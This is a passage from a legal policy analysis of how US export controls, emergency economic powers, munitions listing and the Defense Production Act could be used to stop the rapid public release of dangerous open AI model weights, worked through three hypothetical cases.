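2. The forbidden acts. The company needs a licence before it makes the weights available for public download, shares them over a peer-to-peer network, or gives them to anyone else who will do so.
3. The authority. For a biological danger BIS cites section 744.4 and ECRA's power over support for such weapons. For a cyber danger it cites section 744.22(b). In either case it can add section 4817(b)(1).
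4. The finding. BIS summarises the evaluation in a page, without the dangerous details, and explains why public release creates the risk that the cited provision covers.
5. What stays legal. The company may keep selling access through its own servers, and its foreign employees may keep working on the model.
6. The next steps. The company can apply for a licence through BIS's online system and can show new test results to a named official. The requirement lasts until BIS changes or withdraws it in writing.
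7. The penalties, and a demand that the company list everyone outside it who already has the weights.

The fifth item removes the argument about remote access. Rozenshtein noticed that a broad control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model, and the fifth item avoids this problem too. But a foreign employee who keeps access might leak the files, so officials who feared this would have to accept a more disruptive letter.

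Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that "is-informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions do, according to S&P Global (2026). ECRA still directs the Secretary to consult those departments "as appropriate", but a phone call might be enough. Kessler also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, did the technical assessment of Anthropic's models. In Case A that assessment is already complete. The time estimates below assume that BIS has an earlier letter to adapt and that its lawyers work on nothing else.

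| Step | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Evaluators write a summary that the government could show a judge | 3–6 |
| BIS lawyers choose the authority and draft the letter | 3–6 |
| Justice Department lawyers and other departments comment | 4–10 |
| A senior official reads and signs it | 1–3 |
| BIS emails the letter and phones the company to confirm receipt | up to 1 |

The total is about 11 to 26 hours. If the evaluation arrives on Tuesday afternoon, the company could have the letter by Wednesday evening. This is consistent with June's events, when Anthropic received its letter three days after the launch, though nobody outside the government knows when the drafting began. Lutnick signed that letter, but section 744.22(b) gives the power to BIS, so the Secretary's schedule need not cause a delay.

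Officials could spend Thursday writing to any cloud companies that received the weights early, since the developer's letter might not cover them. BIS should also tell the hosting site about the developer's letter, because a site that knows of a coming violation is at legal risk if it takes part. If the developer announced that it would upload anyway, BIS could issue a temporary denial order, which ECRA permits in order to prevent an imminent violation. Disobeying that order would be a further offence.

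Once the company has the letter, the Friday upload could hardly go ahead lawfully, even if BIS eventually approved it, because Congress has said in the U.S. Code that BIS should generally decide licence applications within 30 days. BIS would probably refuse, because it reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and ECRA requires refusal where publication would materially contribute to a biological weapon.

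In Case B, a letter to the Chinese developer would probably have little effect, so BIS would have to write to the American hosting site instead. In Case C, BIS could require the site to get a licence before letting anyone else abroad download the files. But by then the developer has published the weights, and the site's lawyers would reply that published material is no longer subject to the EAR.

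## The exclusion for published information, and whether it can be closed in time

The hosting site in Case C could rely on the exclusion for published material. The developer in Case A could also try to rely on it before the upload, by arguing that the EAR do not cover an act that will itself make the weights public.

### What counts as published

The exclusion, in section 734.7 of the EAR, currently covers unclassified technology or software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). The section gives five examples: subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, posting on public websites, and sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to certain people with the intention of publishing it. Putting weights on an open Hugging Face page seems to count as posting on a public website.

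An export licence controls who receives something, so BIS gains little by refusing a licence to send a foreign customer a document that anyone can read in a library. The exclusion also keeps export officials from regulating ordinary scientific publishing.

Weights on a public download page do not always count as published, because section 734.7 requires that they be available "without restrictions" on further dissemination. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that an open-weight model's status depends on its licence terms. Some model licences make the downloader accept limits on use and redistribution, according to the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. If a licence forbids users to pass the weights on, the developer has arguably not published them. It is less clear whether a ban on, say, military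 use has the same effect, since section 734.7 is about dissemination. But the government could not rely on this argument for long, because the developer can switch to a permissive licence in minutes.

### Whether the upload itself needs a licence

The weights in Case A are subject to the EAR on Thursday night, while they are on the company's own servers, but no longer are by Friday evening, when they are on a public page. The dispute is about the upload that makes them public.

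The government would first point to the regulation's tense. "Has been made available" describes something that has already happened, and no member of the public has the files yet when the company sends them out. On this reading, the company exports controlled technology, and the publication that follows does not excuse it. The government could add that under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release*, an act that causes a release of technology needs authorization to the same extent as an export would. It also has a good practical argument that if posting never needs a licence, an engineer could end the controls on drawings of a chip factory by putting the drawings on the internet, and BIS could not forbid the most damaging export possible.

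Changes in the official wording also help the government. The guidance printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) had a section on technology that "has been or will be published". Section 734.7 now covers future publication only in its fifth example, about submissions. Section 734.8, as given on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website, excludes the results of fundamental research if they are "intended to be published", so BIS evidently knew how to cover future publication when it wanted to.

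The developer would reply that section 734.7 lists posting on the internet as a way to publish, so it would be strange if the same act were a violation. Older questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) support this reading. In one, a researcher asks whether it matters that an Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. BIS answered that "the transaction is not subject to the EAR", although the researcher might face penalties under other laws for breaking the terms of the grant. Another answer explained that the EAR did not cover technology made public by the transaction in question. BIS has since removed these answers, which weakens them as authority but doesn't show that BIS adopted the opposite view.

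BIS would interpret the exclusion first, because no other agency decides what is subject to the EAR. Judges sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation. They are less willing when the reading is new, and they usually resolve real doubt about a criminal prohibition in the defendant's favour. The developer probably has the better argument under the present text. A letter might still stop the Friday upload, since few executives would risk prison to test BIS's reading, but if the company sued, the exclusion would be its strongest ground for challenging the letter.

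If the developer in Case A were a university laboratory that had always meant to publish its model, it could also rely on the research exclusion, and a company might try to do the same. BIS would have a stronger case against a developer that gave the weights to cloud companies before launch. Those companies are not the public, and they do not resemble the recipients in the fifth example, such as co-authors, journal editors and conference organisers. If any of the cloud companies is foreign, BIS has a fairly ordinary claim that the developer exported the weights to it.

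### What BIS decided in January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) only general control on model weights was entry 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights (“parameters”) of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

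Under the rule's counting method, a simple network with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process each piece of training data and another 4N to adjust the parameters, so training on D pieces takes 6ND. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every input would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments on which language models train. Fine-tuning also counts towards the total.

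Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS made an exception for companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories, if the recipient met security conditions. The rule put no new restriction on using a model through its developer's servers, the kind of access Commerce cut off in June 2026.

A note to 4E091 excluded any weights that had been "published" as section 734.7 defines it. It also excluded models that others built from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the relevant total, whichever was higher. A second note excluded closed models that were no more capable than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have removed some closed models from control too.

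BIS did not restrict open weights because it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also said that open weights helped safety researchers, people defending against cyberattacks, and small companies such as makers of translation software. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks, and it promised to keep watching.

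This is awkward for the government in Case A. If BIS knew of no open model above 10^26 operations, the first developer to use the exclusion at that scale would have to publish a model that 4E091 covered until the moment of upload. BIS evidently thought the developer could do this without a licence. But BIS wrote "for now", which suggests it thought it could change this policy, and its reasons depended on facts that may no longer hold. A finding that one model gives serious help with an attack would be a good reason to treat that model differently.

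China has since proposed a similar threshold. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft's technical criteria include 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. Like BIS in 2025, the Chinese ministry would not restrict access through hosted services, but its draft could restrict open weights.

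### Whether the Diffusion Rule is still law

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, but a year later it had not formally done so. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect at that date. It is unclear whether Commerce has since published a rescission, and GAO cannot make Commerce enforce the rule.

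Reviving 4E091 would do little for an official in Case A, because the entry excludes published weights. It might still forbid the company to send its weights privately to a foreign customer, but only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a model could be dangerous after far less training than that. A company that suddenly faced penalties under a rule Commerce had publicly promised not to enforce would also have an obvious complaint about fairness.

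### How BIS has narrowed the exclusion before

BIS has twice written an exception into section 734.7 to keep certain files controlled after publication. The older one concerns encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption software from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's control list, and BIS's guidance on publishing expressly did not apply to that software.

Under today's paragraph (b), published encryption software in control-list entry 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Compiled software is not subject to the EAR if it is publicly available and its source code satisfies section 742.15(b). For most public source code, the conditions are now easy to meet, so nearly all developers can avoid the controls. A developer who uses non-standard cryptography must email BIS and the National Security Agency the web address or a copy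 of the code. Since 2021, other developers have not had to send either.

The newer exception, paragraph (c), dates from January 2020, after lawsuits over a company's plan to post designs for printable guns. It applies only when a file meets all of these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism).
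- The firearm or part belongs to one of four control-list entries.
- Somebody has made the file available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as G-code, which gives instructions to machine tools.
- The file is ready to insert into a machine that will use it to make the part.

A magazine article about gunsmithing stays outside paragraph (c), and so does a drawing that no machine can use as it stands. Weights resemble the files inside it, because a computer with the right software can load them and run the model straight away. A paragraph for weights could borrow the same structure:

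> (d) The "parameters" of an artificial intelligence model remain subject to the EAR when made available to the public in an electronic format ready for running or further training the model, if BIS has identified the model, by rule or by written notice to a person who holds the parameters, as presenting an unacceptable risk of use in a biological weapon or a destructive cyberattack. This paragraph applies to compressed and further trained versions, and to parameters made available before BIS identified the model.

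BIS would have to mention paragraph (d) in the opening words of section 734.7(a), and add a matching exception to section 734.8 so that a developer could not rely on the research exclusion instead. Paragraph (d) would only keep the weights subject to the EAR. BIS would still need an is-informed letter, or a new entry on the control list, to require a licence. Developers could still publish papers about the model freely.

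The phrase "by written notice" would let BIS adopt the paragraph in advance and name a dangerous model within hours of its appearance. It would also give officials wide discretion over what people may publish, which is a constitutional weakness. BIS could instead borrow from the encryption exception and require developers of very capable models to notify it 30 days before posting the weights. In Case A, this would have given officials a month to test the model and argue about it.

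### Whether BIS can act alone, and by Friday

The exclusion for published information exists because BIS put it in a regulation, section 734.7. ECRA has no equivalent, and its definition of technology does not exempt information that the public already has. BIS rewrote the section in June 2016 and has amended it three times since, most recently in April 2024. It does not need Congress to amend it again.

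Congress did set a related limit, though, in 50 U.S.C. § 4813(b), which bars controls on informational materials and follows the limits of IEEPA, the emergency economic powers statute. Legion LegalTech invoked this bar against the June directive. If weights are informational materials, repealing section 734.7 would not by itself allow BIS to control them. The bar has an exception where the Secretary finds controls necessary for certain purposes, including preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and preventing attacks on critical infrastructure. Both dangers in Case A could fall within this exception. Section 4817, the emerging-technology power that Commerce cited in June, has its own version of the limit without the exception, which is another reason not to base a letter about weights on section 4817 alone.

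BIS can put a rule into effect quickly, but preparing one can take much longer. Because BIS is exempt from most public-comment requirements, it could issue the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before the Federal Register printed it. But BIS had already spent about a year working on it with other departments and the intelligence agencies, and the White House classed it as a significant regulation, which normally means review by the President's budget office.

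A one-paragraph amendment is much simpler than the Diffusion Rule. If BIS had the text ready and the White House wanted it, officials could perhaps bring it into force between Tuesday and Friday. If they started from nothing on Tuesday, they would be unlikely to finish by Friday without making mistakes that a court could use against them. They should send the letter first and amend the regulation as soon as they can. Even if the amendment came a few days late, it would remove the developer's best argument under the EAR.

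In Case C, the amendment would matter more than the letter because it would bring the weights back under the EAR. BIS could then forbid the hosting site from sending more copies abroad. It should not punish anyone for downloads made before the change.

### Listing the weights as a munition

The State Department could instead treat the weights as a military item. Under the Arms Export Control Act, it keeps the US Munitions List and licenses exports of listed items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Once an item is on the list, the Commerce Department's export rules generally no longer apply to it.

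ITAR has its own exclusion, for information in the "public domain". Stony Brook University's guide *Publicly Available Information* warns researchers that what qualifies depends on which regulations apply. ITAR section 120.34 covers published information that people can get from newsstands, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and similar places. It does not list posting on the internet. Its broadest category, public release in any form, applies only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

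State has read these words to mean that a person needs permission before posting controlled technical data online. If that is right, the timing problem largely disappears, because an unapproved upload would be a violation and would not put the weights in the public domain. But a developer could argue that a free website is the modern equivalent of a public library, so posting there needs no approval. State proposed making the approval requirement explicit in 2015 but never finalized the change, which suggests that the current text is less clear than it would like.

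The Secretary of State normally adds items to the list by amending the regulations, with the agreement of the Secretary of Defense, which can take months or years. But Category XXI of the list allows one official, the director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy, to include an article that isn't listed elsewhere, until State amends the proper category. That official could in principle act before Friday. Congress has barred courts from reviewing whether an item that State designates by regulation belongs on the list. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, and might argue that a one-off decision under Category XXI does not count as a regulation.

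Model weights do not fit easily on the munitions list. State's policy is to list things that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. A model built for offensive hacking might meet that standard, but the case is harder for a general chatbot that students use for homework, even if it can also help to design a pathogen, and harder still if a foreign company already offers something comparable. A listing would also have wide side effects. The developer's foreign engineers would need State's authorization to keep working on the model, and so would any foreign cloud company that already held the weights. BIS can avoid these effects by writing its letter narrowly.

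In Case A, then, State would do better to hold a Munitions List decision in reserve, in case the developer receives the BIS letter and announces that it will publish anyway on the ground that publication is exempt. State would have less success in Case C. The weights were not yet on the list when the developer posted them, so it needed nobody's approval, and the host could argue that they were already in the public domain when State acted.

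## Emergency economic powers

A regulation that excludes published material from export controls limits the Commerce Department's authority over model weights. The President can also act against foreign threats under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which does not depend on that regulation. But Congress wrote a protection for information into IEEPA itself, and in 2020 judges used it to block a President's orders within days.

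### How an emergency order works

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. To use it, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and declare a national emergency. He may then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court counted nine verbs in the main provision, including "regulate", "block" and "prohibit".

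Usually the President signs an executive order describing the conduct he wants to stop, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides which people and companies have engaged in it and adds them to a public list. Listing freezes their property within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them without a licence.

Emergency economic powers can be used very quickly. In April 2025 President Trump raised a tariff on Chinese goods by executive order under IEEPA and raised it again the next day. Officials may not need a new emergency declaration, since dozens are still in effect. A 2005 order covers people who help to spread weapons of mass destruction, and a 2015 order covers certain cyberattacks. Treasury can sanction someone under either order without another presidential signature. But both orders concern people who have already done or supported something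 harmful, and a developer that has not yet published its model may have done neither, so the President would probably have to sign a new order for Case A or Case B.

The maximum criminal penalties are the same as those for export violations, and the civil fine is similar, at $250,000 (which Treasury adjusts for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

### A US company giving weights away

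IEEPA fits Case A badly, although not because the weights are free. Massey (2025) argues in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that open-source software avoids restrictions on trade and investment because people can use it without a transaction. That is a problem for rules about sales or investments, but IEEPA also covers a "transfer" or "exportation" of property, and a free download to another country could be either.

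The foreign interest is harder to find. On Thursday night an American company owns the weights and keeps them on its own servers. The company may have foreign shareholders, but owning shares in a company does not ordinarily give them ownership of its files.

The government could argue that each foreign downloader has a property interest in the weights, because the downloader will acquire a right to use them and OFAC's definition of a property interest includes "future" and "contingent" interests. It could also point out that for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, when the old export-control statute had lapsed, Presidents used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force. Those regulations covered American goods that no foreigner owned before the sale. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court also described IEEPA as a way of "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

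This argument applies only to copies that go abroad. When an American downloads an American company's weights from an American site, no foreign interest is involved. In practice, the order would still stop the release because, as with an export letter, the company cannot tell who is downloading the weights.

The developer could also object that the threat does not come from abroad, because the model is an American product. The government would answer that the threat is the foreign hackers or terrorists who would use the model. The government would probably win this point, because judges rarely second-guess a President's declaration of an emergency.

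A Harvard Law Review essay called IEEPA an "even shakier" basis than the export rules for the June order against Anthropic, partly because OFAC has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. That seems a minor obstacle, since IEEPA lets the President act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and he could name one company in an order. The essay's other main reason, the Berman Amendment, is a much more serious obstacle.

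### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988, took away the President's power to use IEEPA against imports and exports of publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials". Treasury interpreted the amendment as protecting only works that were already finished when the parties made their deal, so an American publisher could not safely commission a new book from an author in an embargoed country.

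Congress rewrote the provision in 1994, according to the amendment notes to *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code. The new version protects "any information or informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress also added compact disks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds to the non-exhaustive list of examples. The provision bars the President from regulating this trade "directly or indirectly", whether or not it is commercial.

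Courts decided the best-known cases on the word "indirectly". On 6 August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and gave the Commerce Secretary 45 days to say which transactions to ban. The Secretary published five prohibitions on 18 September. The first would have removed the app from American app stores on 27 September, and the others would have cut off services such as internet hosting on 12 November.

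TikTok sued on the day the list came out. Nine days later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban. It was the first ban under the order and was due to start that day, 52 days after the order.

The government argued that it had restricted only deals between businesses and had left users free to exchange information. Nichols replied that the purpose and effect of the bans were to reduce the number of American users to zero, so they at least indirectly regulated the videos and news those users shared. He also noted that the amendment expressly protects commercial materials, so a deal could not fall outside it just because it was between businesses.

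Nichols had to distinguish *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a dealer in Cuban posters challenged restrictions on travel to Cuba. The D.C. Circuit upheld those restrictions because travel was too tangential to importing posters. The TikTok bans were much more closely connected to the information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020) highlighted his point that, on the government's reading, a President could shut out a foreign news wire by claiming that it carried propaganda.

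Three TikTok creators sued separately in Pennsylvania. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) reports that the judge first refused them a temporary restraining order, partly because they had not shown irreparable harm, but later blocked the November bans. She compared the videos to the films and photographs on Congress's list. Nichols blocked the remaining bans in December. According to ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, he found that the government's aims included stopping the export of data and the import of propaganda. He also faulted Commerce for failing to consider alternatives.

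A California judge blocked the ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, in September 2020 on different grounds, because its users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. That ban also covered hosting, as O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* explains.

All these rulings were preliminary. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided what the Berman Amendment covers, and Congress later dealt with TikTok in a separate statute. The rulings still suggest that a court might block an order in Case B, because forbidding Hugging Face to accept a Chinese company's files would interfere with those files more directly than the app-store ban interfered with users' videos.

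### Whether weights are informational materials

The exemption for informational materials clearly covered TikTok's videos because Congress had listed films and photographs in it. Model weights are not listed, and no court has decided whether the exemption covers them. Legion LegalTech raised the question in June and then dropped its suit.

A developer would first argue that weights are covered by the phrase "any information", because they record what a model learned from its training data and the amendment applies regardless of format. Congress added CD-ROMs to the amendment in 1994, when they often carried software. The developer could also point to the amendment's exception for certain export-controlled material, which Congress would hardly have needed if technical information never counted as "informational".

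The government would argue that people read, watch or listen to nearly everything on the list, but that nobody reads weights, which a computer loads to perform tasks. Courts often give a general phrase a meaning similar to the specific examples around it, and under that approach weights look more like a machine part than a publication.

The government could also cite *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which the Third Circuit rejected a defense based on the Berman Amendment and upheld the conviction of an engineer who had marketed chemical-engineering software to Iranian companies. But the court deferred to Treasury's narrow reading of the amendment, and since 2024 judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves.

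I think the developer has a slightly better argument. Congress broadened the wording after an agency had read it narrowly, and Treasury's old objection about works that do not yet exist does not apply to a finished set of weights. A judge who had just seen evidence of a biological danger might well disagree.

### The exception for weapons and terrorism

If weights are informational materials, the government needs an exception to restrict them under its emergency economic powers. The exception in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* removes protection from exports that are "otherwise controlled for export" under section 4604, which covered national-security controls. It also removes protection from exports controlled under section 4605, which covered foreign-policy controls, to the extent that those controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Material covered by the espionage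 laws is also unprotected.

A model that helps people build biological weapons seems to be exactly what Congress had in mind. The exception still has three problems.

First, Congress repealed both sections in 2018, when it passed ECRA, and never updated the exception. A developer could argue that nothing can now be "controlled" under a section that no longer exists. The government would answer that ECRA continued the old system, and that Congress did not mean to weaken weapons controls in a law written to strengthen export control.

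The government could also cite *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), in which the Supreme Court explained that a reference to a specific section normally adopts that section as it stood when Congress made the reference. On that view, the repealed sections still define the exception. This argument would help the government most with biological weapons, because BIS already had controls for them under the old law. A letter about a hacking model would have a weaker link to the repealed sections, because the military-intelligence rule that Commerce used in June dates from 2021.

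The second problem is that the President can use the exception only if the weights are "otherwise controlled", meaning that some other export control already covers them. In Case A no such control exists on Tuesday, so BIS would have to send its letter first. Once the company has that letter, an emergency order adds little. The order would be more useful after the upload, when the developer can say that the weights are published and the EAR no longer apply. But if the developer is right, the weights are no longer "otherwise controlled" either, and neither the letter nor the exception would apply. BIS could fix both problems by amending section 734.7.

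The third is that the exception covers only exports. In Case B the weights are uploaded from China to an American site, so the upload is an import. If weights are informational materials, the President cannot use IEEPA to forbid that import, even if the model helps people build weapons. He could try to stop the American site from sending copies abroad, since those are exports.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

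IEEPA orders must also concern "property", and the government's only serious attempt to treat open-source code as property failed. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. Users deposit cryptocurrency into a common pool and withdraw it to a different address, which makes the money hard to trace. A North Korean hacking group used it to launder stolen funds. In August 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its programs on its sanctions list.

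GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed the Tornado Cash source code and suspended several developers' accounts on the day of the listing. In September, OFAC explained that Americans could still work with the open-source code as long as they did not use the service to move money, and GitHub restored it. The listing had kept the code off its main host for about six weeks, although by OFAC's account the law did not require this. An official who deliberately left a host uncertain about its legal risk, hoping it would overreact in the same way and delay a model, would come close to the informal pressure that the Supreme Court condemned in *Bantam Books*.

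Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions and won in the Fifth Circuit. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett held that property must be something a person can own. Tornado Cash's main programs did not qualify, because in 2020 more than 1,100 people had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' control over them. After that, nobody could alter the programs, delete them or exclude anyone from using them, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in place.

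Treasury replied that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a program is a tool for providing a service, not a service itself. He acknowledged that this left a gap in the law but said Congress would have to fill it. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

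Before an upload, weights are clearly property under this test, because one company has them and can keep everyone else out. After the upload, the developer cannot switch off other people's copies, much as the Tornado Cash developers could not switch off their programs. But each copy is on somebody's disk and its holder can delete it, whereas nobody could delete the Tornado Cash programs from the blockchain. The developer may also keep a copyright, which Willett accepted as ownable property, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Treasury could therefore argue that a Chinese developer still has an interest in a copy on an American server. That argument is weak if the developer has given everyone permission to use the weights for any purpose.

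### What the tariff ruling changes

In February 2026 six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that these words, separated by 16 others, "cannot bear such weight".

The decision restricts an order about weights less than it may seem to. Tariffs are taxes, and none of the statute's nine verbs refers to taxation. An order against publication would rely on the statutory terms "prohibit" and "exportation", and the Court described prohibiting transactions as an ordinary use of IEEPA. It expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

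The Court's reasoning is less favorable to the government. The Court rejected the government's argument that a President who can ban imports must also be able to do something milder, such as tax them. It also found it significant that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for exceptionally important powers. The government could point out that restricting software is not wholly new, since IEEPA once supported the export rules on encryption code. But a judge who reads IEEPA's verbs as closely as the Court did will probably read the Berman Amendment closely too.

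### What remains for Cases A and B

In Case A, IEEPA is a poor first choice. Officials would need the President's signature, an argument that a foreign interest is involved, and an answer to the Berman Amendment that depends on a BIS letter, so they would do better to send the letter alone. The letter raises a similar problem under ECRA, but ECRA's exception does not refer to repealed sections. If the company ignored the letter, the President could issue an order against exporting the named weights. This would add a second set of penalties but might give the developer another ground to sue.

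Case B is more promising because a foreign company owns the weights, so the foreign interest is obvious. If Treasury listed the developer, Americans could no longer sell it chips or cloud computing, and many foreign banks would avoid it. An American site would also have to consider whether keeping the company's account open was a prohibited service. All this could happen within hours of the President's signature.

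A listing would be easier to defend if it rested on the company's earlier conduct, such as smuggling restricted chips. Blocking the publication might then be a side effect, like the restriction on the poster dealer's travel in *Walsh*. But if Treasury listed the company three days after a worrying evaluation and one day before a release, a judge would probably conclude that the purpose was to stop the release. The site could still argue that the Berman Amendment lets it receive the files, and the TikTok rulings would support that argument.

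The developer could also post the weights on a server in China, where the listing would not stop anyone from downloading them. A company that fears losing its American suppliers might delay a release to avoid being listed. Once Treasury has listed the company, it largely loses that reason to wait, so the government may gain more from a private warning than from the listing.

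## The Defense Production Act and wartime control of communications

The President's emergency economic powers fit Case A badly because they require a foreign interest and the developer is American. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) has no such requirement. But Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the President could make American companies produce and deliver what the military needed, and an official who wants to stop a publication would have to use it to make a company withhold something instead.

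### What the President can order

Section 101 of the Act gives the President two powers. He can issue a priority order, which requires a company to accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

Wilfully disobeying either kind of order is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, far less than for an export violation. Section 707 protects a company from liability if obeying an order forces it to break other contracts. That could reassure a developer that had promised cloud companies access on launch day.

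A priority order would achieve little in Case A. The government could demand a copy of the weights and the company would have to deliver it first, but the company could still post the same files on Friday. Officials might try to add an exclusivity clause to the contract, but Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and an open-weight developer does not normally sell exclusive rights.

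Nothing in the Act plainly lets the President forbid a company to publish. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The allocation power is the only remaining one that could plausibly support such an order.

### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

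The DPA is in force until 11 December 2026. In early December Congress still had no budget deal, and the White House had sent it a list of requests for another stopgap law, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Congress will probably extend the DPA again in that law, but an official should check the expiry date before drafting an order.

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably place new orders under priority contracts they have already awarded. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, including the liability protection in section 707. Section 101 and the information-gathering power in section 705 are not among them.

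Congress may also narrow the Act. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it until September 2031 but limit section 101 to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Senate had no matching bill in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit might not hinder a President much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

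### Reserving a model for the government

Suppose the model in Case A finds software flaws better than any earlier model. The government wants to use it to repair systems at power companies and hospitals before attackers find the same flaws. It issues an allocation order that reserves the weights for this work and forbids the company to distribute them to anyone else until the repairs are finished.

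The Act's wording supports this argument more than one might expect. The Act defines "materials" to include products and related technical information, and "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department's regulations also recognise a type of allocation order called a directive, which can require a company not to do something, and an order not to upload the weights looks like one.

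There is also a fairly close precedent, in which the government used the DPA to stop companies from delivering their own products to willing customers. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to bar companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to keep them in the country.

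Masks were scarce, and a mask sent to a hospital in Toronto was no longer available to a hospital in New York, whereas the government can use its copy of the model weights no matter how many other people download them.

This difference matters because of a condition in section 101(b). The President may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings:

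- The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence.
- The government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Posting weights for anyone to download is clearly general distribution, so the condition would apply. Both findings would be hard to defend because the government could get all the copies it needs with a priority order.

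The government's best reply is that defenders' head start over attackers is scarce. The model helps defenders most while attackers don't have it, and publication would end that advantage. This is a real defence need, but a head start is not obviously a "material", and almost any secret would be scarce in the same sense. The Commerce Department's regulations also reserve allocation for cases where supply is insufficient or where priority orders would severely disrupt the economy. The argument is weaker still for a model that poses a biological danger, because the government's main aim would be to keep people from getting the model, whether or not the government had a use for it.

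*Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, adds to the difficulty. The DPA's requisition power was still in force when Truman seized the mills, but he did not use it. The government told the Supreme Court that the requisition procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand", but the Court ruled against Truman.

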